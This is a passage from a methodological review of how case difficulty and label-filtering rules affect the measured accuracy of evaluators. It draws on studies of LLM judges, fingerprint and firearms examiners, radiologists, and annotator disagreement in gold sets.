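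The threshold model predicted this decline for a developer who upgrades a model but keeps the same judge. The gold set would not show the decline, because its wrong answers would still come from the old model. A gold set can also underestimate the judge's accuracy if its wrong answers come from a stronger model than the one the judge will assess.

Using the same judge for two models can also distort a comparison between them. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B answered correctly 10.3 percentage points more often than Gemma2-9B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap was 2.5 points. The filter helped the smaller model more because its mistakes were easier to catch.

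### Mistakes that resemble the judge's own

The solver's relation to the judge matters as well as its strength. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) used 37 models and nine benchmarks to compare how judges treated their own solutions, solutions from models in the same family, and solutions from other families. Judges tended to accept wrong solutions from themselves and from models in their own family. Judges that were better at solving problems accepted more of these, but were slightly less likely to accept wrong solutions from other families.

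One possible reason is that strong models check their work as they go. Lu and colleagues searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If a model has already looked for mistakes, the remaining ones are those it missed, and it may well miss them again as a judge.

Lu and colleagues also measured how similar two models' solutions were, using text embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers. In 132 pairings of 12 models, judges accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions resembled their own. But similarity is hard to separate from strength, because two strong models will often both be right and so write similar solutions. Neither this study nor Zhou and colleagues' shows how much a judge's error-detection rate falls because the solver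 is strong and how much because it resembles the judge.

Tasks that were easy for the models to solve were generally also easy to judge. Filtering by a judge helped most in mathematics and logic puzzles, and less on factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it.

### Judges that have the answer key

A judge with a reference answer doesn't have to solve the problem, but it still has to decide whether the answer it is grading is equivalent to the reference. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter than the Judge*, examined this step on Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level problems. A mathematician edited 647 problems and set aside 247, including some that required a proof or a missing picture. Five models answered the remaining 4,181 problems in this revised set, called Omni-MATH-2.

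Two models, GPT-5 mini and Omni-Judge, graded the answers using the reference answers. Omni-Judge is an inexpensive model that the benchmark's creators had trained for this purpose. The table shows how many percentage points higher or lower each tested model scored with Omni-Judge than with GPT-5 mini.

| Model | Easiest quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Hardest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
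| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −2.5 | −3.9 | −5.7 | −6.7 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | −3.1 | −4.7 | −5.9 | −9.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −3.3 | −4.7 | −8.7 | −12.0 |
| GPT-5 | −2.3 | −2.0 | −1.6 | +2.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | −1.5 | −1.4 | +1.1 | +3.9 |

Ballon and colleagues conclude that the judges disagree more as problems get harder. This is clear for the first three models, and the disagreement is large enough to affect the ranking, since Gemini 3 Pro came first only with GPT-5 mini as the judge. For GPT-5, the gap between the judges' scores is the same size in the easiest and hardest quarters. But these gaps are net differences, so disagreements in opposite directions cancel out. The judges disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers, or about 8%, but their scores for it differed by little more than two points in any quarter.

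Two mathematicians examined 100 of those 338 disagreements to see which judge was wrong. Fourteen cases had a fault in the dataset, usually in the reference answer. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the rest, mostly because it misjudged whether two answers were equivalent. Sometimes the answers differed only in how far a fraction had been simplified. In a harder case, GPT-5 gave ⌈n(n+1)/3⌉, which is n(n+1)/3 rounded up to a whole number, while the reference answer was a sum of n terms. The two are equal, but proving it takes some work, so a judge may have to do mathematics even when it has the reference answer.

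The 96.4% is a share of the disagreements, not of all Omni-Judge's judgments. If the sample is typical, Omni-Judge made about 280 mistakes that GPT-5 mini avoided, which is 7% of GPT-5's answers. The audit could not find mistakes that both judges made, but such mistakes do occur. In 28 of the problems set aside for missing pictures, GPT-5 pointed out that it lacked the information to answer. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 responses wrong, and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong.

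Both judges graded every answer, so their verdicts can't differ because they saw different solvers or problems. The solvers and problems could still be why the gap widens with difficulty. Harder problems may have more complicated final answers. They may also have more errors in the key, since the researchers did not systematically check the reference answers. The audit covered only GPT-5's answers and did not report results by difficulty.

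### Near-correct solutions

Stronger solvers tend to make less obvious mistakes, but their solutions also differ in style and method. Another way to study subtle mistakes is to look at solutions that are almost right. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* (2026) reports that models often miss localised errors in such solutions, accept correct solutions more reliably than they reject wrong ones, and are more accurate when given explicit marking criteria.

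Its main finding is that models are often less accurate at checking solutions than at solving the same tasks, in multiple-choice reasoning, programming and multi-step problems. This agrees with JudgeBench's coding results but not its mathematics results, where models judged better than they solved. But the two kinds of accuracy are not directly comparable, because guessing helps a judge more than a solver. Judging accuracy also depends on the wrong solutions in the test, so a model might check more accurately than it solves when the mistakes are crude, but less accurately when they are subtle.

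### The same questions with closer answers

Most of the evidence so far comes from problems with a single right answer. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also includes open-ended requests from real users. Its test, SAGE, has an easy set and a hard set that use the same 650 questions, with six answers to each. Six models of very unequal strength wrote the answers in the easy set, while Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all the answers in the hard set, so those are closer in quality.

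A judge compares each pair of answers twice, once in each order, and may call a tie. SAGE measures the share of pairs on which the two verdicts conflict. Across 13 judges, this share rose from an average of 15% on the easy set to 41% on the hard set. The table shows results for five of the judges and for a group of graduate students who compared answers to 50 of the questions.

| Judge | Conflicting verdicts, easy set | Conflicting verdicts, hard set |
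|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 27.9% | 46.4% |
| Graduate students | 14.5% | 33.2% |

The rankings also changed. GPT-4o-mini was far more consistent than Claude 3 Haiku on the easy set but less consistent on the hard one. Different students judged the two orders of each pair, so their conflicts, unlike the models', include disagreements between people. The students spent 10.4 minutes per comparison on the hard set and 7.3 on the easy set.

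The questions are the same, so the increase must come from the answers. But the hard set's answers are closer together than the easy set's and probably better on average, so the design can't separate the two effects. One model's style could also have caused the increase, so Feng and colleagues had another model, Qwen3-235B, write a new hard set. The share of conflicts for the judge they tested barely changed, from 38.8% to 38.6%.

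SAGE measures consistency, not accuracy. A judge that always preferred the longer answer would look very consistent, and wavering between two equally good answers does no harm. Feng and colleagues found that less consistent judges made more errors on two benchmarks with human labels, with rank correlations of about 0.8 and 0.9. This suggests that SAGE can help identify better judges, but it doesn't show how much accuracy any judge loses between the easy and hard sets.

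Comparing models of different strengths resembles judging the easy set, while choosing the best of several attempts by one model resembles judging the hard set. A developer who validated a judge for comparing models would overestimate its consistency in choosing among one model's attempts.

### Cases that people and models find hard

If people and models struggled with the same cases, a developer could use disagreement between human annotators to find hard cases for a model judge. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do, using 1,600 news summaries from SummEval. Eight people had rated each summary's coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance from 1 to 5. Seventeen small open models, with up to 14 billion parameters, scored the same summaries.

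Low scores alone don't show that a summary is hard to judge, because it may simply be bad or have strict raters. Cong and colleagues therefore used a Rasch model, a statistical method from educational testing, to predict each score. For summary i, rater r and quality d, the model is

log [P(score = c + 1) / P(score = c)] = θ<sub>i</sub> − ρ<sub>r</sub> − δ<sub>d</sub> − τ<sub>c</sub>

Here θ is how good the summary is, ρ is how strict the rater is, δ is how hard it is to score well on the quality being rated, and τ is how hard it is to get from one score to the next. The model was fitted separately to scores from people and from language models. The "residual hardness" of a summary on one quality is the average absolute difference between the actual and predicted scores.

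People and models agreed moderately on how good the summaries were (correlation 0.37) but less on residual hardness (0.15). Between the three expert raters and the seven largest models, the rank correlation was 0.69 for summary quality and 0.09 for residual hardness.

Cong and colleagues then called a case hard if its residual hardness was above the median for that group of raters.

| Quality | Hard for people | Hard for models |
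|---|---|---|
| Consistency with the article | 50.8% | 74.7% |
| Coherence | 57.3% | 34.8% |
| Relevance | 43.0% | 41.6% |
| Fluency | 48.9% | 48.9% |

Overall, 23% of cases were easy for people but hard for models. The figure would be 25% if difficulty for people and difficulty for models were unrelated, so a case that was easy for people was almost as likely as any other to be hard for models. The researchers suggest that consistency is hard for models because they have to check each claim against the article, while coherence depends more on personal standards, which vary between people.

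Using the same summaries for both groups rules out differences in the material, but residual hardness is an imperfect measure of difficulty. The Rasch model gives each summary a single level for all four qualities. A summary that copies sentences from the article may be accurate but badly organised, and its scores will then look surprising even if every rater agrees. Residual hardness also doesn't show who was right, and with only eight human scores per case it is noisy, which lowers the correlation. The judge models were small and used a single prompt, so different cases might be hard for stronger judges.

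*Failing Forward* (2026) found a similar lack of overlap between tasks. From a set of web search queries, it identified the quarter that were hardest for search engines, the quarter that small language models answered worst, and the quarter on which a language model's relevance judgements differed most from those of human assessors. About half the queries in each group were in neither of the other two, compared with the 56% expected if the three kinds of difficulty were unrelated. The measure of judging difficulty includes any mistakes by the human assessors, and judging whether a passage is relevant is a different task from checking an answer. Still, the result suggests that choosing hard gold items only by how badly models answer them would leave out many cases that are hard to judge.

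## Studies of human examiners on easy and hard cases

Human examiners are also much less accurate on some cases than on others. Forensic laboratories and breast-screening programmes have tested hundreds of professionals on cases with known answers. Forensic examiners can decline to give a verdict, unlike most of the language-model judges in the experiments so far, and this makes their error rates harder to interpret.

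### Fingerprint pairs of known origin

A fingerprint examiner compares a latent print, left by accident at a place such as a crime scene, with a clearer print from a known person. After examiners misidentified a print in the investigation of the 2004 Madrid bombing, an FBI review committee recommended research into the accuracy of fingerprint examiners.

Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011), in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, gave 169 practising examiners about 100 pairs of prints each from a pool of 744. The researchers knew the source of each print. In 520 pairs the two prints came from the same finger, and in the other 224 from different fingers. This was a "black box" study, which records examiners' verdicts but not how they reach them.

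The pairs were meant to be challenging. For the different-finger pairs, the team searched an FBI database of about 580 million fingers for prints that closely resembled the latent prints. Examiners first decided whether each latent print was usable, and 23% of all decisions were that it was not. If it was usable, they compared the two prints and chose identification (same finger), exclusion (different fingers) or inconclusive.

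Examiners made six false identifications in 4,083 comparisons of prints from different fingers, a false positive rate of 0.1%. They wrongly excluded 7.5% of the same-finger pairs. Eighty-five percent of the examiners made at least one wrong exclusion, although 65% had said they were unaware of ever having made one since their training.

Wrong exclusions were concentrated on particular pairs. Ulery and colleagues estimated that two examiners would both wrongly exclude the same same-finger pair 0.85% of the time, compared with about 0.3% if all such pairs had been equally hard. Once one examiner had wrongly excluded a pair, a second had about a 16% chance of doing the same, three times the average. In most of the worst pairs, distortion made the ridges appear to flow in a different pattern. Fifteen of 18 examiners wrongly excluded one such pair and none identified it, so an answer key based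 on their majority vote would have been wrong.

The examiners' difficulty ratings were a good predictor of whether an exclusion was correct, though they rated 13 of the 450 wrong exclusions "Very Easy/Obvious".

The false identifications did not follow this pattern. In five of the six cases, a large majority of examiners correctly excluded the pair, and the examiners who made the errors rated only two of the six comparisons as difficult. Four of the five latent prints involved came from galvanised metal, and processing such prints often made some or all of the ridges look light instead of dark. Six errors are too few to show whether difficulty affects the false positive rate.

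A later test suggests that case difficulty can have a very large effect. Koehler and Liu examined results from 125 fingerprint agencies on a mandatory proficiency test that included two "close non-matches", pairs of prints from different people with many features in common. According to Duke Law's *fingerprint error rate on close non matches* (2020), 17 of 107 responses to one pair were false identifications (15.9%), as were 27 of 96 responses to the other (28.1%). Both rates are more than a hundred times the rate in Ulery and colleagues' study. They show how badly examiners can do on look-alikes, but they come from only two pairs and don't measure how often examiners encounter such prints.

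Koehler and Liu expect close non-matches to become more common as databases grow. Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues looked for this effect in *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025), using 156 examiners and the FBI's newer database, which can find more similar prints. Examiners made false identifications on 0.2% of different-finger pairs, and one examiner made most of these errors. The researchers found no evidence that the rate had increased since the earlier study.

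### How to count an inconclusive verdict

Many of the hardest pairs in Ulery and colleagues' study never produced an error because no examiner reached a conclusion. On 38% of the same-finger pairs, every examiner either judged the latent print inadequate for an identification or could not decide. The examiners unanimously made the correct identification on only 10% of the same-finger pairs.

The error rate therefore depends on how researchers count inconclusive verdicts. In the 2025 fingerprint data, examiners identified 62.6% of the same-finger pairs, wrongly excluded 4.2%, called 17.5% inconclusive and found the latent print unusable in 15.8%. They wrongly identified 0.2% of the different-finger pairs, excluded 69.8%, called 12.9% inconclusive and found the latent print unusable in 17.2%. The table shows the error rates under three ways of counting, all of which leave out the unusable prints.

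| Treatment of inconclusive verdicts | Error rate, same finger | Error rate, different fingers |
|---|---|---|
| Include them in the total, but not as errors | 4.2/84.3 = 5.0% | 0.2/82.9 = 0.2% |
| Leave them out | 4.2/66.8 = 6.3% | 0.2/70.0 = 0.3% |
| Count them as errors | 21.7/84.3 = 25.7% | 13.1/82.9 = 15.8% |

The dispute is sharpest over firearms, where examiners decide whether two bullets or cartridge cases came from the same gun. In *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, Monson, Smith and Peters (2022) had 173 volunteers make 8,640 comparisons, and estimated false positive rates of 0.7% for bullets and 0.9% for cartridge cases, and false negative rates of 2.9% and 1.9%. *A call for open science in forensics* objects that well over 40% of the verdicts in this study, often called Ames II, were inconclusive. Each examiner decides when the evidence is too weak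 for a conclusion, so an examiner who calls comparisons inconclusive more readily can have a lower error rate without being any better at telling guns apart.

*The Neglected Error* (2024) cites a similar argument by Scurich that an inconclusive verdict should not count as "a pass". Researchers who run such studies reply that it doesn't count as a success either. In *Reply to Kukucka*, Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022) defend their use of this approach in a study of handwriting examiners. Inconclusive verdicts do not raise the false positive and false negative rates, but they lower the rates of correct identifications and exclusions, and the study reports several ways of counting them.

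An inconclusive verdict can be justified, because some prints and bullets contain too little information for anyone to reach a conclusion, but it can also be a failure by the examiner. *Blind testing in firearms* compares an inconclusive verdict to a toxicology sample below the detection limit, but adds that laboratories should investigate when an examiner fails to reach a conclusion that the test was designed to allow. One way to tell the two situations apart is to check whether other examiners succeeded. In Ulery and colleagues' study, 23% of decisions on same-finger pairs missed an identification that at least one other examiner made, but only 4.8% missed one that most of the others made. These figures include wrong exclusions as well as inconclusive verdicts.

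The main problem in measuring an evaluator's accuracy is that examiners can remove hard cases from their own scores by calling them inconclusive. Suppose an examiner judges 60 easy cases with 95% accuracy and 40 hard ones with 60% accuracy. If the examiner has to decide every case, we expect 3 + 16 = 19 errors. If the examiner instead calls 30 randomly chosen hard cases inconclusive and decides the other ten with the same 60% accuracy, we expect 3 + 4 = 7 errors. With no change in the examiner's ability, the error rate falls from 19% to 7% of all cases, or 10% of the cases decided, but rises to 37% if inconclusive verdicts count as errors.

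Examiners who have to decide every case seem to make more errors. *Psychometric Analysis of Forensic Examiner Behavior* (2019) lists a study by Kellman and colleagues in which the 56 participants could not answer "inconclusive". Their false positive rate was 3% and their false negative rate was 14%, compared with 0.17% and 7.5% in a study by Ulery and colleagues that the paper also lists. But the two studies used different prints, which may explain part of the difference.

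An inconclusive verdict is also weak evidence about the answer. In *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, a study of 228 firearms examiners, inconclusive verdicts were more common when the cartridge cases came from different guns. In the 2025 fingerprint study, they were more common when the prints came from the same finger (17.5%) than when they came from different fingers (12.9%). A court that treated every inconclusive verdict as neutral would slightly understate the evidence for different guns in firearms cases and for the same finger in fingerprint cases.

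### Police officers who identify drug use

In studies of drug recognition, researchers can choose the dose, which gives them a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on any examiner's verdict. Some American police officers train to judge whether drugs have impaired a driver, and which kind, by questioning, searching and physically examining the driver. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* (Kane, 2013) reviews the research that prosecutors most often cite to show that these officers are accurate.

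In a Johns Hopkins University laboratory study, officers examined healthy young men who had taken known doses of drugs. Officers were less accurate at the lower dose for every drug that the researchers gave at more than one dose. Kane points out that the study's prominent accuracy figures came from doses three and six times the usual prescription level. The study mainly shows that officers can recognise obvious cases, so it has the same limitation as a case-control study that recruits only the sickest patients.

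In a field study, drug recognition officers examined 173 drivers whom other officers had already arrested and who still seemed impaired by drugs after a brief second check. The drug recognition officers said that every driver had taken drugs, and blood tests confirmed this for 94% of them. Kane notes that 94% of the accusations would also have been correct if the officers had chosen whom to accuse by tossing a coin. The officers detected PCP in 91% of the drivers who had taken it, but cocaine in only 19% of those who had taken it.

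Kane judged the quality of the studies without a second reviewer. The coin-toss argument doesn't depend on those judgements, because it follows directly from the study's figures.

### Radiologists in the clinic and on test sets

Radiology allows a more direct comparison, because researchers can test radiologists on mammograms (breast x-rays) with known outcomes and also check their results in ordinary practice. A screening clinic sees so few cancers that measuring how many a radiologist misses may take years. Test sets therefore contain a much larger share of cancers, and often harder cases too.

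Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues (2017), in *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set and Performance in Clinical Practice*, gave each of 83 American radiologists one of four test sets of 109 examinations, and 48 of them later took a fifth set. The sets contained either 15 or 30 cancers. In the harder sets, a panel of three experts had classed 33% of the cancers as subtle and 20% as obvious. In the easier sets, 13% were subtle and 33% were obvious.

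The researchers also knew what radiologists had decided when they first read the same examinations in the clinic, so the effect of the cases can be separated from the effect of the test. In the table, calling a woman back for further checks counts as a positive result.

| Examinations | Setting | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients | Clinic | 87% | 91% |
| Test-set cases | Clinic | 73% to 83% | 47% to 62% |
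| Test-set cases | Test | 72% to 83% | 62% to 69% |

Even when reading in the clinic, radiologists did much worse on the test-set cases than on ordinary patients, especially in clearing women without cancer. This is probably because the test-set cases were harder, although the two rows also involve partly different radiologists. Using the test results to measure ordinary work would therefore underestimate these radiologists, whereas the usual worry is that gold sets overestimate accuracy.

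For the same cases, sensitivity did not clearly differ between the clinic and the test, but specificity was higher in the test. The difference in specificity is hard to interpret because radiologists outside the study made 80% of the original clinic readings.

Hard cases also made the tests better at identifying the stronger radiologists. Across all the sets, a radiologist's rank on the test was almost unrelated to their rank in practice, with correlations of about 0.15 for both sensitivity and specificity. For the sets with 15 harder-to-find cancers, the correlation for sensitivity was 0.46 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.69). Miglioretti and colleagues suggest that obvious cancers don't distinguish between radiologists because nearly all radiologists should find them. They are less sure why sets with fewer cancers gave higher correlations. The threshold model also predicts that a gold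 set of easy cases won't distinguish between evaluators.

All these correlations are probably too low, because the clinical results are imprecise as well. For the first four test sets, the average radiologist had seen only 26 cancers in practice, so a clinical sensitivity of 87% has a standard error of about seven percentage points.

### How a test changes the examiner

People may judge the same cases differently in a test than in their regular work. In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), Gur and colleagues had nine radiologists reread mammograms they had read in the clinic, mixed with others that were new to them. On average, the radiologists had done better in the clinic and differed less from one another there.

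Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, point out that the radiologists in Gur's study had computer-aided diagnosis in the clinic but not in the laboratory. They repeated the comparison with ten Australian readers and kept the information available in the two settings as similar as possible. Each reader judged 200 mammograms from their own past work. Agreement between the clinical and test readings was 0.72 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to the 0.77 for other readers who read one set twice under identical conditions. Agreement fell to 0.69 when the readers could not see the patients' earlier mammograms.

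Readers in this experiment tended to find more cancers in the test than in the clinic, though the difference was not statistically significant. Soh and colleagues warn that tests may inflate sensitivity, but their choice of cases could also explain the increase. For each reader, they aimed to include ten cancers that the reader had found and ten that the reader had missed. A reader who had missed a cancer through a momentary lapse would often find it the second time. With so many past mistakes in the set, the number of cancers found would tend to rise even if the test had no effect on the reader.

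How common cancers are may also affect examiners' accuracy. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe secretly added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Cancers made up about 1% of the cases, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 cases, half of which had cancer, in a test they knew was part of a study, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

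The false alarm rate was 27% in the test and 20% in the clinic, though this difference could be due to chance. Evans and colleagues think the radiologists were less ready to report an ambiguous sign when cancer was rare. The junior doctors who read x-rays with and without red dots seem to have adjusted their threshold in a similar way. The test also differed from the clinic in other ways, so the share of cancers may not fully explain the results.

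If this effect is the main one, a gold set in which half the answers are wrong would overstate how many errors a human evaluator catches in work that is nearly all correct. This could happen even if its cases were exactly as hard as the target cases. A set with many hard cases and many errors could therefore mislead in two opposite directions, and the score would not show which effect was larger.

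### What tests of examiners can measure

Forensic laboratories can avoid some of these problems by hiding tests in examiners' ordinary work. CSAFE (2025), a forensic science research centre at Iowa State University, describes a blind test of this kind for fingerprint examiners. Over two and a half years, the Houston Forensic Science Center added 144 test cases with 376 latent prints to its examiners' casework. CSAFE reports that the examiners made no false identifications and only two wrong exclusions when the database search returned the correct person's print.

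The examiners nevertheless concluded that 41% of the test prints had no match, although the matching prints were in the database. They made few wrong exclusions when the search returned the right print, so in most of these cases the search must have failed to return it. A black-box study that gives examiners ready-made pairs would not detect such search failures. One limitation of the blind test was that only 1.6% of its prints were too poor to compare, and CSAFE recommends that future tests use the full range of images found in casework.

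An open test can also make a task harder than it is in practice. The firearms examiners in Monson and colleagues' study often commented that they lacked information they would normally have, according to *Accuracy, Repeatability, and Reproducibility of Firearm Comparisons Part 1* (2021). For example, they could not fire the gun again to produce more samples. It is also unclear whether examiners use the same standard in a test as at work. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility of forensic pattern-matching evidence* notes that little is known about how examiners decide what counts as enough evidence in real cases.

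These studies are most useful for comparing accuracy between kinds of case. Fingerprint researchers know the right answer without asking an expert, so they can measure the difficulty of a pair of prints by how many examiners get it wrong, then test whether another examiner gets it wrong too. This gives direct evidence that people are less accurate on some cases than on others, and it can reveal cases where most experts are wrong.

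An overall error rate is harder to apply elsewhere, because it depends on which cases the researchers chose. *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (2022) says that many researchers still use such results to make claims about the error rate of a whole discipline. Ulery and colleagues, however, said that their rates do not apply to all situations. Most of their examiners agreed that the prints were representative of casework, but the researchers considered it impracticable to get a truly representative sample of examiners or cases.

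## How removing disputed items changes a gold set

Unlike fingerprint researchers, most builders of gold sets have to ask people for the right answers. When these annotators disagree, the builders need a rule for which items to keep. One such rule, consensus filtering, drops disputed items, which can remove many of the hard cases.

### The usual rules

The mildest rule for disputed items is a majority vote, which removes none of them. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), which tests AI agents that use software tools, had three people label each of 100 recorded runs and took the majority verdict as the reference. *AMA-Bench* (2026) had at least two people label each of 300 answers and used a third person to settle disagreements, which also removes no items.

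Some rules for building a gold set remove items that annotators disagreed on or were unsure about. Krumdick and colleagues dropped responses without a clear majority verdict, including those that most annotators had marked "Not Sure". Only 54% of their cases had three identical labels, so a unanimity rule would have removed almost half.

Builders of gold sets remove disputed items because a single annotator's mistake would otherwise end up in the answer key, and careful annotators seldom make the same mistake. Contested labels are also a poor test of an evaluator.

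Some rules keep disputed items but give them all the same label. *Tiny Moves* (2026) counts an error in a scientific hypothesis only if both annotators flag it. If each annotator independently spots a subtle error 60% of the time, both will flag it only 36% of the time. The other 64% of subtle errors are labeled as sound work in the answer key, so an evaluator that catches them loses marks.

### The arithmetic of unanimity

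Suppose three annotators independently give each item one of two labels, and each is right with probability p. All three agree with probability p³ + (1 − p)³, where the second term is the chance that all three are wrong. If only items with unanimous labels are kept, an easy item (p = 0.95) has an 86% chance of being kept and a hard one (p = 0.60) has a 28% chance.

If the original pool has equal numbers of easy and hard items, about 25% of the items that remain are hard. Some of these still have wrong labels. All three annotators are wrong on 6.4% of hard items (0.4³), and these make up about 23% of the hard items that remain.

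The table compares this rule with two others. The last column gives the novice evaluator's true accuracy on the items each rule keeps. As in the earlier example, the novice is right on 95% of easy cases and 60% of hard ones.

| Rule | Easy items kept | Hard items kept | Hard share of gold set | Wrong labels among hard items | Novice's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three | 100% | 100% | 50% | 35% | 77.5% |
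| Unanimity of three | 86% | 28% | 25% | 23% | 86% |
| Unanimity of five | 77% | 9% | 10% | 12% | 91% |

Stricter agreement rules reduce the share of wrong labels in the whole gold set from 18% under a majority vote to 6% when three annotators must agree unanimously and 1% when five must. But they also raise the novice's score by almost 14 points, with no change in skill, because they remove the hard cases.

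All of this assumes that annotators err independently and that every hard item is equally hard. Shared misconceptions keep more hard items in the gold set and make their labels less accurate. Suppose half of the hard items trigger a shared misconception, so that each annotator is right on only 30% of them but on 90% of the others. Average accuracy is still 60%, but now 55% of hard items get unanimous labels and stay in the gold set, and 31% of those labels are wrong. Among the remaining items that trigger the misconception, 93% are labeled wrong.

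Some items lead evaluators to agree on the wrong answer. In Ulery and colleagues' study, 18 examiners judged the most misleading fingerprint pair, and three of them picked at random would all have given the wrong answer 56% of the time.

Agreement can also rise without a gain in accuracy. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, used disagreements among five judge models to find and rewrite unclear parts of a marking rubric. The judges then agreed more with one another about the SummEval summaries, but their agreement with expert ratings did not detectably change. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, changed by −0.007 (95% confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021). On two other datasets, the rewriting had no clear effect on either kind of agreement.

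### A hundred labels for the same item

Disputed items may be hard or ambiguous, and three or five labels are too few to tell which. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected 100 new labels for each of several thousand items. For most of these items, the task is to decide whether a statement follows from a short text, contradicts it, or does neither. They included 3,113 items from SNLI and MNLI, two widely used datasets that had five labels per item and treated the majority label as correct. On each of those 3,113 items, only three of the five original labels had agreed.

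Among items with three-to-two splits, the new majority differed from the old one on 25% in SNLI and 32% in MNLI. These items were a minority of each dataset, so the changes amount to about 4% and 5% of the full development sets.

One text describes a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones, and the statement is that she is listening to music. Three of the original five annotators thought that this followed, but 93 of the 100 new ones thought it didn't, presumably because headphones can be silent. Another text describes a person gliding with a huge parachute, and the statement is that the person "is falling to safety". The original annotators also split three to two on this item, but the new ones split 50 to 50. A unanimity rule would have removed both the headphones item, which has an answer that some people miss, and the parachute item, which seems to have two defensible answers.

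The majority label can change even when 100 people label each item. Nie and colleagues gave a sample of 200 items from each dataset to another 100 people, and the two groups had the same majority label on 94% of the SNLI items and 86% of the MNLI items. The researchers also collected 50 labels each for 100 SNLI items on which the original five annotators had been unanimous. They found some disagreement on these items, though much less than on the split items.

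Language models of the time, such as BERT and RoBERTa, matched the majority label on about 90% of the items with the most agreement and about 50% of those with the least. Some of that drop must come from the labels, because when people are evenly divided, the majority label is close to random and no model can predict it reliably. The drop therefore doesn't by itself show that the models were less skilled on hard cases, but removing the disputed items from the gold set would have raised the models' measured accuracy.

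To screen out careless workers, Nie and colleagues tested them on items where more than 95% of 50 earlier annotators had agreed, and blocked anyone who scored below 75%. They could not screen workers by agreement on the real items, because they wanted to measure genuine disagreement.

### Counting the people who disagree

An alternative to filtering is to ask how many people would agree with each verdict. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) applied this idea to classifiers that detect toxic comments, misinformation and adult content. Developers usually score such classifiers against the majority label, which treats everyone in the minority as mistaken.

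Some people in the minority are mistaken, of course, and people also contradict themselves. Gordon and colleagues therefore tried to estimate each annotator's "primary label", the one that person would give most often if asked repeatedly. Their method uses questions that the same annotator answered twice. If an annotator departs from the primary label with probability p, two answers will conflict at a rate r = 2p(1 − p), so

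p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

In one group of closely contested comments, annotators contradicted themselves 29% of the time, which gives a p of about 18%. The method then removes the expected noise from the observed split. If 60% of annotators called a comment toxic, the estimated share whose primary label is "toxic" is (0.60 − 0.18)/(1 − 0.36), or about 65%.

A popular classifier design was tested on a dataset of 1.8 million comments from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Against majority labels, its AUROC was 0.973, meaning it almost always scored a toxic comment above a harmless one. Against the estimated primary labels, its AUROC was 0.726. The share of toxic labels it caught fell from 83% to 50%, while the share of its toxic flags that were correct barely changed (53% to 51%). Many comments that the majority considered harmless had offended a minority, and majority labels did not count the classifier's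 failure to flag them as errors.

Most of this drop comes from disagreement among people, since even an imaginary classifier that always predicted the majority label would have an AUROC of only 0.734. The table gives this classifier's accuracy on four other tasks, on all of which it would score 100% against majority labels.

| Task | Accuracy against individual labels | Accuracy against estimated primary labels |
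|---|---|---|
| Credibility of news articles | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| Adult content on web pages | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Objects in images | 90.1% | 91.1% |
| Meanings of a word in context | 98.7% | 99.7% |

A majority label therefore loses little when annotators judge which sense of a word a sentence uses, but a great deal when they judge whether an article is credible. The exact figures are less certain than this pattern. The credibility dataset had only 50 articles, and another way of estimating p raised the imaginary classifier's AUROC on toxic comments from 0.734 to 0.806. Gordon and colleagues also checked the method on comments that some annotators had labelled at least three times. It moved the measured accuracy 27% of the way towards the value given by those annotators' most frequent labels, so much of the noise remained.

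Filtering can also affect one class much more than the other. Gordon and colleagues cite a study of 24,000 tweets with a reported agreement of 92%. A majority of annotators labeled 5% of the tweets hate speech, but only 1.3% received that label unanimously. A unanimity rule would discard about three-quarters of the tweets that the majority considered hateful. A moderation system's error-detection rate would then be measured on only the most blatant quarter, even if the set as a whole still looked representative.

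### Judges scored against contested labels

Recent studies of language-model judges show the same dependence on human agreement. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026), five people rated each of about 30,000 proposed continuations of a conversation, and all five agreed on roughly a quarter of them. The researchers scored judges by their agreement with the most common human rating.

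| Human agreement | Judge answering yes or no | Judge rating from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two of five | 0.755 | 0.34 |
| Three or four of five | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| All five | 0.93 | 0.63 |

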